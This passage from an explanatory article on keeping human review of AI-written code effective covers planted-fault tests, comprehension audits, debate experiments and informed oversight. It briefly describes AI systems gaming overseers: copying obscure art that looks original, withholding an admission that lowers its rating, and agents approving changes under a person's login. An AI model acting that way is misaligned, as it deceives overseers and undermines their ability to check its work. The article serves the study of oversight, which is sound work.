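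The executable specifications caught every fault. They were almost certain to, because each was written to expose a fault that its author already knew about. Tests written in ordinary work would miss more. All the code in the experiment was faulty, so the results don't show how often the tools would flag good code by mistake.

In one early run, Zietsman accidentally left comments in the code that stated the rules, and Claude compared the code with them. This spoiled the experiment, but it suggests an easier remedy, since attaching the refund policy to each pull request might help both AI and human reviewers. Someone still has to know the rule, write it down and keep it up to date, or reviewers will rely on outdated rules, as with Amazon's old wiki.

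### Testing the reviewer

Ines might not use independent evidence even when she has it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output, and giving those who miss them a break, a different task or more training. This measures the detection rate directly, and could supply the proof Green wants from institutions before they rely on human oversight.

The method is slow. If three of the 60 changes Ines reviews each day contained a planted fault, the shop would need almost seven weeks to test her on 100 faults. The faults also have to resemble real ones, and somebody must make sure that none reaches customers.

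Managers could watch for signs that are easier to collect, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who stops asking for information when the stakes rise. These are harder to interpret, because people also get faster as they learn. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge performance. People may also learn to score well without reviewing carefully. If the shop timed Ines's reviews, she could leave each file open for five minutes while she did something else.

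### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed testing what people understand about their own work. Their paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, is aimed at the leading AI companies, where AI now does much of the research. It quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Expert auditors with inside access would choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would study it without telling the team, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and run like an oral exam. The team could use AI to find and display things, but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the design, code and process, at least one person would have to give an adequate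 explanation. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since that is beyond the field.

If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit could lose its permission to release anything. The company wouldn't punish individuals, which should make the audits less likely to produce scapegoats.

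The auditors would check only a sample. If people don't adequately understand a fraction *q* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A 99 per cent chance requires 17 audits if *q* is 25 per cent, and 90 if *q* is 5 per cent. A small programme of audits could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but might easily miss a few dangerous gaps.

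Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

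Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit work in bulk, each with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. In projects that were active throughout, it fell only to around 40 per cent.

Comments by human reviewers fell more sharply. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 46 per cent as many comments per line on work without detected AI use as they had in early 2024, and 36 per cent as many on work with it. But the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so the total number of comments would be roughly the same as before, or slightly higher. Reviewers may be working as hard as ever but spreading their attention over far more code. AI-written code may also be wordier, and so need fewer comments per line.

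These figures show that attention is stretched, but not whether audits would help. No company has tried one. Auditors might be lenient with a company that pays them, and teams might cram, although the short notice should limit this. But having to explain their work aloud could dispel people's illusion of explanatory depth, which Spinellis blamed for some poor reviews. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If that holds here, the possibility of an audit may help as much as the audit itself.

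### Time, practice and friction

Many of the other ideas in Mitchell and colleagues' inventory concern the reviewer's working day. Employers can enforce breaks, move people between tasks, and split long periods of oversight among several people. Reviewers can keep their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. They shouldn't benefit personally from what they approve or have targets that reward volume.

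Software can add deliberate *friction* at important moments. It might ask what assumption an approval rests on, or offer a choice of options instead of a yes-or-no question. It might also make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. That failed to protect the doctors in the heart-sound trial, so companies should test friction that sounds sensible, because it may not work. Mitchell and colleagues expect breaks, rotation and separate roles to keep working even when the reviewer's judgement is failing, because these measures don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

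They based these proposals on earlier research into automation and attention, and didn't run their own trials. Some of the measures conflict. Rotation keeps reviewers alert, but a reviewer who moves to a new product every month may never learn how the refund code works. Early evidence also suggests that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

The main drawback of careful review is the time it takes. If each review takes half an hour, Ines can do 12 in six hours, not 60. The shop would need four more people like her, or some other way to handle the remaining 48 changes a day. Giving reviewers more time is therefore realistic only if the shop also reduces the number of changes to review.

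### Recording who decided

At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent did something on behalf of Eric, not that Eric did it. This would have cleared up part of the confusion at Bashi AI, where agents approved changes under a person's login.

An approval marked "on behalf of Eric" doesn't show whether Eric made the decision. A better record would name the account that sent the approval, the person who decided, if there was one, and the evidence that person used. Adding two lines to each approval takes little effort, and a later investigator could at least see which changes nobody claims to have judged. The record can't prove that the person read the evidence, and an agent could also fill in the lines.

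Amazon also holds people responsible for the agents they deploy. If an agent brings down a service with a script it wrote, the person who deployed the agent is accountable for the outage, even if they never approved the script. That gives them a good reason to choose the agent's permissions carefully, but it doesn't help them recognise a bad script.

### When the system knows more than the reviewer

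All these arrangements assume that somebody could judge the work with enough time and the right evidence. That assumption can fail when an agent knows things its overseer doesn't. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the problem of evaluating such an agent *informed oversight*.

In one of his examples, someone is training an AI system to make original art. The overseer can't always tell an original picture from a copy of an obscure one, though the AI may be able to. If the overseer rewards pictures that look original, the AI can learn to copy things the overseer won't recognise.

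Showing the overseer how the agent reached its answer might help. According to *informed oversight*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the overseer could then use all the information the agent has. But this works only if the overseer understands something about how the agent thinks, at least what it knows that is relevant to the work.

Another idea is to reward the agent for explaining itself. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers an agent that tries to maximise the overseer's rating plus a score for how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. If admitting that it copied a picture earns the agent two points for informativeness but loses it five on the rating, it scores higher by not admitting it.

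Sometimes the overseer can't follow even an honest explanation. Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and give up anything the AI might do that they can't understand.

### Debate

Researchers hope that AI can help people judge such work. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Tom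 was in that position with the agent's summary, although a good agent is wrong much less than half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and a single AI adviser on claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. They designed the study so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share who chose the right answer from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI adviser, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

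The debates corrected some false beliefs, but the people who read them did only slightly better than a coin toss. Each part of the study had only about 100 people, so even that small advantage is uncertain. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

AI judges gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop may have been due to chance. In another test, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer after a debate, and their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. When the copies were free to disagree, a lone copy with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone copy with the wrong answer. A company that uses several AI reviewers should probably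 have them vote before they see one another's opinions.

An earlier study looked at a model that is usually right, which is closer to everyday use. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75 per cent of them right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the rest on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

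Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy helps less as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

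*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in its regular work.

### Is a reviewer with AI help still an independent check?

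How well a reviewer can judge AI-generated work depends partly on what the AI shows them. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance in their fact-checking study. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. When raters saw only search results and quotations from sources, the assistance helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Giving this assistance to the people who checked the AI's least confident answers raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

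Ines can open the shop's refund policy and read it herself, so a quotation from it is independent evidence even if an AI found it, unlike a verdict that the code follows the policy. But a helper can also mislead by choosing what to show. In earlier consultancy experiments, many judges made the wrong judgment because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Looking things up isn't always enough. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the fact-checking study, even the quotations stopped helping once raters had improved with practice, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. An arrangement that works at first may therefore need retesting as reviewers gain experience.

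A little algebra separates the person's contribution from the helper's. Let *a* be the chance that the helper flags a fault, *h* the chance that the reviewer rejects the work when it does, and *u* the chance that the reviewer rejects faulty work when the helper says nothing. The detection rate is then

*d* = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

Suppose the helper flags 80 per cent of faults and the reviewer acts on 95 per cent of those warnings. If she also catches 40 per cent of the faults the helper misses (*u*), *d* is 84 per cent. If she comes to rely on the helper and *u* drops to 5 per cent, *d* is still 77 per cent. The shop would see only a modest decline, even though she had almost stopped catching the faults the helper misses. The helper might miss some of these because the same model wrote the code.

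The shop could measure *u* by planting faults that it knows the helper misses. If the work is beyond the reviewer's ability, *u* will be close to zero, and more effort or time won't raise it. The shop would then need a different second check, perhaps trying the change on a few orders first and having somebody work out those refunds by hand.
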